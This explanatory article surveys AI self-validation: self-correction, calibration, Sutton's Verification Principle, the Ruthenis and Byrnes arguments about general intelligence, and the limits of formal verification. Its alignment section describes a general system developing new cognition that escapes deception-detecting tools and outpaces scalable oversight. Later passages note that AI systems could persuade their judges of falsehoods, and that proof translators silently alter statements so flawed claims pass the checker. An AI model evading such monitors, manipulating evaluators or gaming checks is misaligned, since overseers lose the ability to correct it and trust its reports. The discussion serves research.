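# Self-validation as a requirement for general intelligence

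## What it means for a system to check its own work

Self-validation, which many sources call self-verification, is a system's ability to judge its own outputs by means it controls. People do it when they reread a letter or add up a column of figures twice. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described a mathematician's work as 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*. Self-validation matters in artificial intelligence because most questions don't come with an answer to check against. Developers can train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on problems they already have answers to, but a generally intelligent system, one able to work across the whole range of subjects that people do, would spend much of its time on problems nobody has solved. Researchers disagree about whether such a system must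 be able to tell for itself when its work is right, and about whether it could do so without new evidence from outside.

### One proof, five checks

Suppose an AI system has written a proof of a formula that physicists need. The system can reread the proof line by line. A second run of the same system can judge the proof, or derive the formula again and compare the results. A colleague can read it. Somebody can translate it into the language of a proof assistant and run it through that program, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Physicists can also use the formula in a calculation and compare the result with a measurement.

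Rereading often misses an assumption that the author never thought to question. Voevodsky and Misha Kapranov published a theorem in 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson published a paper indicating that it might contain a mistake. As Siobhan Roberts recounts in Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky checked the details for years and still believed the result was right. In autumn 2013 he confirmed that it was false. He and Kapranov had proved the difficult cases but never looked at the simple one. Simpson's doubt was correct, but it came eight years after publication, and Voevodsky did not think mathematics could rely on such checks, because readers rarely go through a hard technical argument in detail when they trust its author.

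Repetition has a different weakness, which is that it can reproduce the original error. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and physicists compare its measured magnetism with the value that theory predicts. Hayakawa and Kinoshita, in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution to the muon g-2*, re-examined a term that they had earlier calculated as −55.60 × 10⁻¹¹. They repeated their original steps and got the same number. Two other groups had also independently reached a negative value. But newer papers by Knecht and colleagues had found the term positive, so Hayakawa and Kinoshita tested their algebra software on an identity whose correct value is −24. The software, as they had been using it, returned +24. The term was in fact positive, and correcting its sign and that of a related term reduced the gap between theory and measurement from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations.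 The measurement alone could not have located the fault, since a gap of that size might also have come from a flaw in the experiment, new physics or chance. These figures are now out of date, because Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) updated the prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*.

Voevodsky began using a proof assistant in response to his own errors. A proof assistant's check is about as reliable as any, but it covers only the statement entered into it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a formal checker cannot determine whether the solver understood an ambiguous question as the asker meant it.

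### Who checks, and where the evidence comes from

In these cases, it is easy to confuse who carries out the check with where the evidence comes from.

| Check | Who carries it out | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The system | What it already knows |
| Second run | The system | What it already knows, sampled again |
| Colleague's reading | Someone else | Another reader's knowledge |
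| Proof assistant | The system or someone else | A program with fixed rules |
| Calculation and measurement | The system or someone else | An experiment |

In a *self-run check*, the system carries out the test itself, but the result is new evidence from outside the system. For example, a system can translate its proof for a proof assistant, submit it and read the verdict, which doesn't depend on the system's opinion. Similarly, a robot described by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2001) tests its idea of a chair by trying to sit. An *internal check* uses only reasoning, consistency and what the system already knows, without new outside evidence. Rereading and the second run are both internal checks. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's test of their software was self-run because they chose it and ran it themselves, and it gave them the +24, which they could not have found by rereading the derivation.

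In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly distinguishes judging ideas by new external evidence from judging them by "internal discernment", a sense of whether they are plausible and fit with what one already knows. In his account, natural selection relies only on external evidence, mathematicians without proof assistants rely only on discernment, and most human intellectual progress relies on both.

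Research on language models usually divides feedback into two kinds, by whether it comes from the model itself or from outside. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) count humans, other models and tools all as outside sources, and in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) do much the same. This puts a model that runs its own code and reads the error message in the same category as a model whose work a person marks. The grouping is useful for measuring a model's unaided judgement, but poorly suited to judging whether a system could work without supervision, which depends mostly on whether it can run a test itself or must wait for a person to mark its work.

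*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and sorts them by the source of the judgement: a person, a predefined rule, a separate neural model, or the robot's own control model. Scores from the robot's own control model require the fewest resources. They measure whether a movement looks reliable or familiar to that model, so a familiar-looking failure may still score high.

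Both questions depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess using a built-in simulator with a hard-coded checkmate detector. It seems clearer to count such fixed tools as outside the system, because nothing the system learns can change how they work, though one could also call the detector part of AlphaZero.

### The basic terms

*Ground truth* is the fact or verdict that determines whether an output is right, regardless of the system's own assessment. For a prediction of the muon's magnetism, the ground truth is the muon's actual magnetism. A *label* is an answer recorded as correct for a question and used to grade or train a system, such as the number 18 stored with a school problem about selling nine eggs at two dollars each. People make mistakes when they write labels, so a label can differ from ground truth.

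An *external verifier* is anything outside the system that tests its outputs, such as a proof assistant, a test suite, an experiment or a human grader. For example, mathematicians formally graded the answers in the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics. Nature reported the results, which came out on 10 June 2026. Any such test needs a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a right output. A program can meet the specification "Return a list in ascending order" by returning an empty list, unless the specification also requires the original items.

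The *generator* produces an output and the *checker* judges it. In self-validation, both belong to the same system. In another of Sutton's examples, the generator is the routine that takes a robot down the stairs to the lunchroom, and the checker is a separate test of whether the robot has arrived. Sutton complained that robots of that time had many such routines but hardly any such tests.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts no wrong output and *complete* if it rejects no correct one. A test suite with three cases is unsound if it passes a program that fails on a fourth case. A checker that compares answers character by character with the label "0.5" is incomplete because it rejects "1/2". Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

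The four checkers in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) illustrate several of these terms. One requires an exact match with the label, one tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and one runs a program against supplied test cases. The fourth is a language model that answers yes or no. It receives the correct answer along with the question, so it carries out the check itself but relies on a label for evidence.

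*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, treats calibration as a realistic expectation for a fallible model, which would report how likely it is to be correct given its limitations.

### Self-correction, self-consistency and confidence

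*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using language models to refine their responses while answering, possibly with outside tools. A model can do this without self-validation. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, revise its answers to school mathematics problems. They checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When they removed the key and the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds.

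Stav and colleagues found that newer models improved on many tasks by revising their work unaided. But they also found that when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsidered its play in the word game Codenames, it changed its initial clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It replaced so many clues that it could hardly have been telling good ones from bad.

A system can also recognise an error without correcting it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem-proving model that, on hard competition problems, recognises that its proof is invalid but runs out of room to repair it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reviews earlier research that likewise separates finding a mistake from correcting a known one.

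Self-consistency is agreement among repeated answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. On the same kind of school mathematics this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote cleans up slips that differ from sample to sample. Agreement can serve as evidence in an internal check, but the vote itself judges nothing: if all 40 samples misread the question in the same way, the misreading wins unanimously. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* gives a rough measure of the problem. If K samples have a common pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth about

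K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 samples and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two, and no amount of further sampling gets past two. The formula concerns averages and is only a guide for votes. Disagreement can mislead as well. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that on questions with several right answers, samples may differ although every one is correct, and a method that reads disagreement as doubt then flags the model as unreliable.

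A system can attach a confidence score to an answer without examining the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence that models give to an answer presented as their own with the confidence they give to one presented as the user's. Models gave some wrong answers close to 0% confidence when these were presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as their own. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated system may be unable to identify its errors. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 70% confidence, but those scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

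Developers also have difficulty checking their models' work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presents an internal model's attempts at the ten problems of the first round and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in later proved wrong.

### Checking while answering and checking in training

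A system can use a check while answering to decide which answer to release and whether to try again. In training, the result of the check is used as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to produce more of what the checker accepts.

To build DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the checker's scores to reward a generator. They noticed that when the generator had to write and analyse a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the checker easily found flaws. So they made accurate self-grading part of the reward, weighting the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. When solving a problem, the finished model grades its own proof and revises it until it gives the proof full marks or reaches a limit on attempts.

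According to Wan and colleagues, how much damage a checker's mistakes do depends on whether something is searching for outputs that it scores highly. Its errors tend to average out when it only ranks candidates produced without reference to its scores. But if its scores serve as a training reward, a single region of outputs that it scores too high can make it useless, because training will find that region. A system that keeps revising its work until it passes its own check is presumably running a small search of the same kind.

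A system can check its answers internally and still depend on outside evidence from its training. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a checker that learns from feedback the model writes while it can see a reference solution. At answering time, the checker works without the reference solution.

### The question in dispute

In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton proposed a "Verification Principle", which says that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. The principle leaves open where the evidence comes from. On one reading, the system has to carry out its own checks but may run experiments or call a proof assistant. On a more demanding reading, its internal checks have to be good enough to rely on when no outside evidence is available. Someone who thinks that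 nothing can replace ground truth from the world may accept the first reading and reject the second.

The dispute is about systems meant to work across many domains, including those with no labels or ready-made tests. The first question is whether such a system must be able to judge its own outputs. The second is whether internal checks can keep its judgements reliable over a long run of work when no new outside evidence is available, or whether its judgements will drift until ground truth corrects them.

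## The argument that general intelligence needs self-validation

Three writers make the main case that a general system must judge its own work. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued from the history of chess programs and hand-built databases. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argued from what seems to separate human thought from that of animals and existing AI. Byrnes argued from how mathematicians work. All three think a system is limited as long as it depends on others to correct it, but they disagree about what should replace that correction. Sutton wants the system to test its beliefs against the world. Ruthenis and Byrnes also expect it to make progress by thinking, without new evidence.

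### A system that maintains its own knowledge

Sutton starts from the practical problem that if a system can't tell whether it is working properly, a person has to find and repair its faults, so the system can't grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. His slogan for this is "Never program anything bigger than your head".

Early chess programmers wrote rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were too many kinds of position, and as the rules multiplied they interacted in unexpected ways, so the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched ahead soon overtook them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored each possible move by exploring the positions that could follow from it. Sutton counts this as verification because the search shows that the move leads to a good position, without a person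 having to judge it.

Deep Blue verified very little else, though. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored unfinished positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it never tested. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did test and improve its own scoring. Sutton also points out that almost no planning programs of the time checked their knowledge of what each action would do. A programmer can enter the moves of chess accurately but can't know in advance how long tomorrow's drive to work will take. A system can therefore check its choices thoroughly and still depend on people for the standard it uses.

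Sutton applies the same test to databases of general knowledge. CYC, the best known, was an attempt to write down common sense as a huge collection of facts, and it had no way to find out whether a statement such as "birds have wings" was true. In a companion essay written a day earlier, he adds that the people who enter such facts often mean different things by the same words. He acknowledges that verification is harder than entering facts. Anyone can type that there is a book on the table, but a robot that wants to verify it has to know, among much else, what picking up a book looks and feels like. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because a robot that tests its idea of a chair by trying to sit can improve that idea by itself. Without such tests, a robot that mistakes something for a doorway and can't get through learns nothing from the failure unless a person corrects it.

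The system runs these checks itself. Even Deep Blue's search, which uses no observations, applies the rules of chess, and the program cannot change those rules. Neither essay requires a system to reach reliable verdicts by reflection alone.

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025, Sutton applied the idea to language models. He thinks of knowledge as claims about a system's stream of experience, which the system can test by seeing what happens. He said a language model in conversation has no such ground truth, because nothing in its ordinary use defines the right thing to say. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton answered that an unexpected event still wouldn't surprise such a model or change it. This reply concerns learning and doesn't refute Patel's observation that a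 model can catch some of its own errors within a single answer. Sutton did treat mathematics as a special case, in which a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

Sutton's closest thing to an internal check is the *value function*, a system's learned estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and in the learning method Sutton favours, that rise in confidence rewards the capture long before the game ends. He thinks the same mechanism could guide somebody through ten years of building a company. Until the outcome is known, the system has only its own estimate to go on, but that estimate is a prediction, and the outcome will show whether it was right.

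Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He divided discovery into producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). He argued that generative AI that only imitates examples can produce variations but can't tell which are good, so valuable new ideas are lost. He also named several systems that can evaluate what they produce, including AlphaGo for the game of Go, AlphaProof for mathematics and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) objects that these examples undercut his verdict on language models. That seems right, since Claude Code is a language model that can run programs and see whether they work. His complaint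 makes more sense if it applies only to language models used without any evaluation, which is roughly how The Decoder reads it.

The talk allows more kinds of evaluator than the essays do. A person who picks the best of several generated images counts, and so does a clear goal such as checkmate or a program that runs. On this account, discovery needs an evaluator, but the evaluator has to be part of the system only for Sutton's further goal of fully automating discovery.

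### Progress by thinking

Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, a computer's ability to run any program given enough memory and time. A pocket calculator lacks this ability, however fast it is. Ruthenis describes a system without general intelligence as a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which need "external ground-truth signals" such as trial and error to refine them. When the system's tasks change, someone who already understands the new ones has to redefine success. A general system can form new concepts, plan with them and use them to build further concepts, so its abilities can grow through its own thinking.

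Byrnes gives a more concrete example. If a group of mathematicians were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, without needing any new data. AlphaZero can also improve without new data, but it has a simulator that detects checkmate, and an AI system that searches for proofs can use a proof assistant to check them. Mathematicians built up their subject for centuries without either tool. Byrnes attributes this to their discernment, which he stresses people can apply to anything. No program can reliably check answers to questions in moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy or law.

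The mathematicians are good evidence that internal checks can support a month of real progress, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence about where good judgement comes from. Each arrives with years of training, during which teachers, textbooks and referees corrected their mistakes. They also work as a group, so colleagues can catch each other's errors. Errors still survive, and Voevodsky went on believing his false theorem for more than twenty years. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to internal checks, because a careful reader can check a proof against the axioms without needing further facts.

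Byrnes fits discernment into a cycle much like Sutton's, in which progress needs *generation* of ideas, *selection* of the good ones and open-ended *accumulation*, with new ideas building on those that survived. New evidence and discernment can both select ideas, but he thinks discernment matters more. He compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because a researcher needs judgement to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that published papers often contain useful data that nobody has analysed well.

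Byrnes says that discernment can also improve without ground truth to correct it. For example, people who spend a lot of time thinking about mathematics get better at recognising which ideas are plausible and important. He thinks this is missing from the account of the AI researcher Quintin Pope, in which autonomous learning depends on a gap between a system's ability to judge outputs and its ability to produce them.

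Ruthenis and Byrnes both ask for internal checks, but Byrnes is less strict. He allows that an AI system could in principle run the whole cycle on outside evidence, as natural selection does. But he argues that natural selection needs an extraordinary amount of trial and error, which isn't possible for many important problems, such as preventing the harms of a new technology.

### The argument in steps

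None of the three sets the argument out formally. The version that ends in internal checks is roughly this:

1. A general system must make progress in domains where nobody has built a checker.
2. Progress requires telling better outputs from worse ones.
3. In those domains outside evidence is missing, slow to arrive, or useless without judgement.
4. So a general system needs internal checks.

Sutton could accept only the first two premises, since a robot with no ready-made checker can still check by sitting on the chair. The argument needs the third premise to get from checks the robot runs itself to internal checks.

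### Work without a ready-made checker

Premise 1 is easy to believe about moral philosophy or economic policy, and Sutton gives a reason to believe it about ordinary work too. He told Patel that the world is too large for anyone to prepare a system for all of it, so a system that takes a job will have to learn the habits of particular clients and colleagues as it works. Developers will not have written tests for those habits.

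The premise is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what "progress" means. Ruthenis suggests that inventing a new field of science on the spot would be definitive proof of general intelligence, but concedes that most people couldn't do anything like that. If progress means discoveries on that scale, the premise is false of most humans, who are the standard example of general intelligence. It is much more plausible if progress means coping with an unfamiliar problem well enough to move on to the next.

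A system may also manage without a checker in one domain because it learned to judge in another. Developers train language models on problems with known answers, hoping the models will also reason better on problems without known answers. Byrnes reports that this worked to some extent for models like OpenAI's o1 (2024), which improved on new problems in science and mathematics. He had also heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry. The models are old and the remark about poetry is second-hand, so this is poor evidence of how far such skill carries over now. If it carries over widely, premise 1 still holds, but internal checks become easier to acquire, because the system would judge new work by itself with a sense of quality learned from outside evidence in other domains.

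### Who does the selecting

Premise 2 is close to a truism. If nothing separates good ideas from bad ones, both accumulate, as Byrnes thinks happened when misleading AI-generated images flooded search results. But several people or systems can share the work of separating them.

Patel gave Sutton an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People who survive by hunting seals in the Arctic have to prepare bait, find the animal and process the meat so it doesn't poison them. Henrich holds that nobody could work all this out by reasoning. Each generation copies its elders, perhaps with small adjustments, and the knowledge builds up. Sutton agreed, although he regards culture as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

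The commenter cfoster0 makes a similar point in response to Ruthenis's post. Other animals also remember, experiment and pursue goals, cfoster0 argues, and humans pulled ahead because language let them pool what they learned and pass it on. That explanation requires no special capacity for general thought. Ruthenis replied that culture is useful only to a mind that can plan with ideas it has never encountered, and that otherwise many more species would have developed a culture like that of early hominids. Another commenter thought that most animals lack hands suited to using tools. The exchange ended without agreement, and Ruthenis suspected that they would need mathematical models and experiments to take it further.

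Whoever is right about animals, Henrich's seal hunters are a problem for the argument. They made progress, but the selection happened across a whole society over many generations, presumably in part through who went hungry or fell ill. Premise 2 is true of that society but needn't be true of any one hunter. A conclusion about a single AI system therefore requires a further premise, that the system works alone or that it amounts to a society in itself, for example because thousands of copies criticise each other's work. But copies of one model share their training, and so probably many of their mistakes.

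### Evidence that is missing, slow or hard to use

Premise 3 combines several claims, some stronger than others. Where there is no outside evidence, a system has only internal checks to rely on, but human judgement also has its worst record in these fields. Byrnes imagines a sceptic who says that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have made no appreciable progress in fifty years except through ground truth, as when armies gave up old strategies after catastrophic failures and bad companies went bankrupt. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but considers it much too strong.

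The sceptic's objection seems to deserve more weight than that. Byrnes himself observes that evidence settles arguments within a field by letting the people who saw the answer early convince the rest, and that bad philosophical ideas survive because such evidence is lacking. If so, a group without outside evidence has trouble telling whose discernment is good, and a single system would have similar trouble judging its own. This doesn't refute premise 3, but it means a system could need internal checks most in the fields where they work worst.

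The argument is stronger when evidence arrives slowly. A company's founder can't wait ten years to learn whether the first decision was sound, and Sutton proposes the value function for such situations. The system judges for itself until the outcome arrives and corrects its judgement. So even the least demanding of the three accounts includes some internal checking.

The claim that evidence is useless without judgement applies most widely, because it holds even in a well-equipped laboratory. There are always more possible experiments than anyone can run, and a reading on a dial means little until somebody relates it to a theory. Natural selection works without judgement, but it has taken billions of years. The claim supports using internal checks alongside outside evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a system could do without that evidence.

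Ruthenis goes further and argues that thinking can replace experience. Suppose you forget everything about tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily, and only partly because you will have played practice games in your head. You could also guess from the rules, before imagining any games, that the centre square is a good move.

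The example works because the player has the complete rules and only has to work out what follows from them. A winning line is any of the three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre square lies on four of these eight lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so anyone who knows what counts as a win can work out that the centre is valuable. The rules also determine who has won any imagined game. Ruthenis is right that this kind of reasoning can replace a good deal of practice. But in economics or biology, people have to discover the rules, mostly by observation, and thought alone may be unable to decide between two sets of rules that fit the existing observations equally well.

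The premises therefore give good reason to think that a general system needs some internal checking, but little reason to think it could rely on internal checking alone for long. Even the first conclusion is ambiguous, because "need" can mean more than one thing.

### Three meanings of "requirement"

Some writers treat self-evaluation as part of general intelligence. Byrnes distinguishes artificial general intelligence by its ability to work out unfamiliar tasks for itself, through the full cycle of generation, selection and accumulation. Ruthenis describes it partly as the ability to find good heuristics for a new environment without much trial and error. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes the connection less directly. He ranks systems by how many settings people have to choose for them. Narrow systems need many, adaptive systems need none, and general systems also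 form their own goals. The settings include when to stop training, which saved version of the model to keep and how to evaluate it, so a system that needed no such help would have to judge its own performance. Kriuk says that no such system exists yet.

Definitions like these make it trivially true that general intelligence requires self-validation. A system could fail to meet them and still do most of the work that people do. If general intelligence instead means the ability to handle the range of tasks that humans handle, whether it requires self-validation is a question of fact.

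Self-validation might instead be a necessary step toward general intelligence. Human evolution counts against this, because natural selection, which Byrnes says has no discernment, produced people. Ruthenis likewise expects that a form of ordinary training, in which developers supply the measure of success, will produce the machinery of general thought. If that is right, outside signals can produce a system that judges for itself, and self-validation would arrive with general intelligence rather than before it.

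The argument is strongest as a claim about working without supervision, which is the main subject of Sutton's essays. People have to do whatever checking a system can't, and their time and understanding are limited. A supervised system can leave the checking to its users, and Byrnes accepts that AI systems that only generate ideas can contribute to science if people select the good ideas and build on them. Without those people, the system has to check its own work. It can run tests where results come quickly, but it has to rely on internal checks elsewhere.

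Such a system would need more than self-validation. Byrnes thought that the language models available when he wrote already had some discernment but couldn't make lasting use of it. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy scientific community leaves it out of the next textbook. A model could act on such a realisation only within the text it was working on, unless its developers trained it further.

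### Consequences for alignment

Ruthenis draws alarming conclusions for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If generality is a threshold, a system that crosses it will gain abilities abruptly, because its own thinking will start to add to the abilities it gained from training. Methods of control that worked before may fail at the same time. For example, developers might have a tool that finds the part of a model responsible for deception. A general system could develop a new way of thinking that served the same purpose, and the tool wouldn't detect it.

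The same reasoning counts against *scalable oversight*, in which AI models that people already trust supervise stronger ones. Ruthenis argues that overseers without general intelligence couldn't keep up with a system that keeps inventing new concepts, while overseers with general intelligence would themselves need aligning. Developers also couldn't use trial and error, as engineers normally do, because the first serious failure might kill everyone.

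All of this depends on the threshold. Ruthenis's main evidence for it is that human understanding has no obvious limits. People can work out why an octopus does what it does, and they haven't yet found a part of the universe that they can't model at all. But cfoster0 points out that animals and the universe were once very hard to understand, and became easier as people slowly accumulated ideas and instruments. The comparison with Turing-completeness can also be used against the argument. Very simple machines are Turing-complete, yet people still had to write every useful program for them. If general thought has a similarly low threshold, AI systems may have crossed it long ago with no dramatic result.

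Another commenter accepts that universality is all-or-nothing but expects the skills behind it to improve continuously. A further comment offers a model in which both sides could be partly right, the sum of a geometric series:

a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r)

The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. In self-validation, r could stand for the average number of further sound ideas that each sound idea leads to before the system needs outside correction. Steady improvement in the system's judgement would then bring modest gains for a long time and enormous ones at the end. But the gains would grow noticeably before they became enormous, which would give developers more warning than Ruthenis expects.

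A system might also cross the threshold while it was still weaker than a human. People could then study it and learn how to control its successors. Ruthenis accepts that this could happen but doubts that anyone would notice. A weakly general system would still run mostly on its old heuristics, so researchers experimenting on it would learn mostly about heuristics, and developers would probably keep training it until it was dangerous.

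One could test for generality by training a model only on what people knew up to some date and seeing whether it rediscovers what they found next. Ruthenis argues that if the model has to reproduce only a short period of discoveries, it might succeed by combining facts that no single human happened to know, and if the period is long, only a genius would pass. Ruthenis instead suggests taking an obscure branch of mathematics and leading the model through many small discoveries that add up to a large one. The model could succeed only by reusing its own earlier results, so this is close to a direct test of whether it can build on its own concepts. It would be a weaker test of self-validation, because the people leading the model would presumably notice when it went wrong.

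One reader compared the whole argument to a Jenga tower, which falls if a single piece is wrong. The worry has some basis, since ten independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true. Ruthenis answered that the view rests on a lot of evidence about human thought and behaviour, but had not kept a list of the studies.

Byrnes shares part of the concern, but his argument doesn't rely on a sudden jump, and he expects the transition to take longer than a single training run. Experiments and consistency can correct a system's beliefs about what is true, but he worries that nothing comparable corrects its beliefs about what is good. Optimists such as Pope and Beren Millidge reply that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still oppose plagues, and an AI system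 could learn that preference from them. Byrnes answers that this helps only if the system's motives stay stable while its concepts and options keep changing.

The speed of the change depends largely on premise 3. One commenter noted that AI will already be speeding up AI research, and asked why a system that builds on its own ideas should be so much more powerful than that. Ruthenis replied that thinking is faster than experiment and that existing data may already determine many undiscovered answers. The example was protein folding, where AI programs used existing data to find better methods than people had devised. This is a fair example of information that nobody had managed to use, but the programs learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers could check the predictions against new measurements. If most discoveries need such measurements,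 even a system with excellent judgement would have to wait for them, and its overseers would have some time to see what it was doing.

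## External ground truth and the argument that nothing replaces it

Sceptics of self-validation hold that a system that checks only its own work will keep the mistakes it can't detect, so correction has to come from outside. External checks vary in scope, speed and clarity. A proof assistant can check a narrow question almost perfectly. Elections test much broader questions, but the results come years late and people disagree about what they mean.

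### Five kinds of external check

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game simulator | The result of a game under fixed rules | How real opponents will play | Seconds or less |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended | Hours to days for a major proof, including translation |
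| Software tests | The program gave the expected results on the cases tried | Other inputs, and qualities nobody wrote a test for | Seconds to hours |
| Physical measurement | The value of a quantity, within some error | Why it has that value | Seconds to years |
| Customers or voters | What people chose from the options they had | Why they chose it, and whether they chose well | Days to years |

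A game simulator comes closest to perfect ground truth. AlphaZero's checkmate detector makes no mistakes, and the program could play itself millions of times. But a simulator only computes the results of the players' moves. A chess program can supply the moves for both sides, whereas in Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of conquest and negotiation, much depends on what the other people decide to do. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes spending weeks on Twilight Imperium strategies that turn out to be useless about five minutes into the game.

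Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while searching for a proof with a proof assistant, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The slow part used to be translating a human proof into a form the checker can read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. Translation can also expose errors that human readers missed. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. A system that translates proofs itself can check them this way without waiting for anyone.

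Measurement is usually slower, and extra computing power does little to shorten a medical trial that follows patients for five years. Measurement also reveals little about causes, so the muon measurement alone couldn't locate the theorists' error.

Feedback from customers and voters is slower still, and harder to interpret. Reed credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the idea that the only informative test of whether an AI system can run a restaurant is to let it open one. A full restaurant shows that people like something about it, but not whether they like the food, the prices or the location. Voters judge a president every few years, on hundreds of decisions at once. An AI system may also influence the people who judge it. Byrnes points out in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that a system able to convince people of true things will also be able to convince them of false ones. To the extent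 that it does, their approval is no longer independent evidence.

### The specification problem

Each of these checks needs a specification but can't show whether that specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) divide this problem in two for software in *The proof is in the spec*. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but their examples come largely from other people's research.

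One difficulty is that a proof about a program is usually a proof about a mathematical model of the program, and the model may not match the code. Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, keeps its copies consistent using a method called Raft. SysMoBench, a benchmark, reports that when Claude was asked to write a formal description of Etcd's version of Raft, it gave essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

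The other difficulty is that a correct proof may be a proof of the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. This means that there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at every point y. If the translator swaps the order of the two conditions, the statement becomes that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean, the proof assistant that most of this work uses, will accept a proof of either version, so a successful proof doesn't show that the translation is correct.

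Mistranslation can even turn a false claim into a provable one. *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, and it includes deliberately wrong steps. One claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. One translator declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem. Tolmach and Klaus report that all the specially trained translators in the study silently repaired errors in this way, and that those best at translating correct statements did so most.

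The same thing happens with students' work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match. The faithful translation didn't compile, so the system kept revising it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake.

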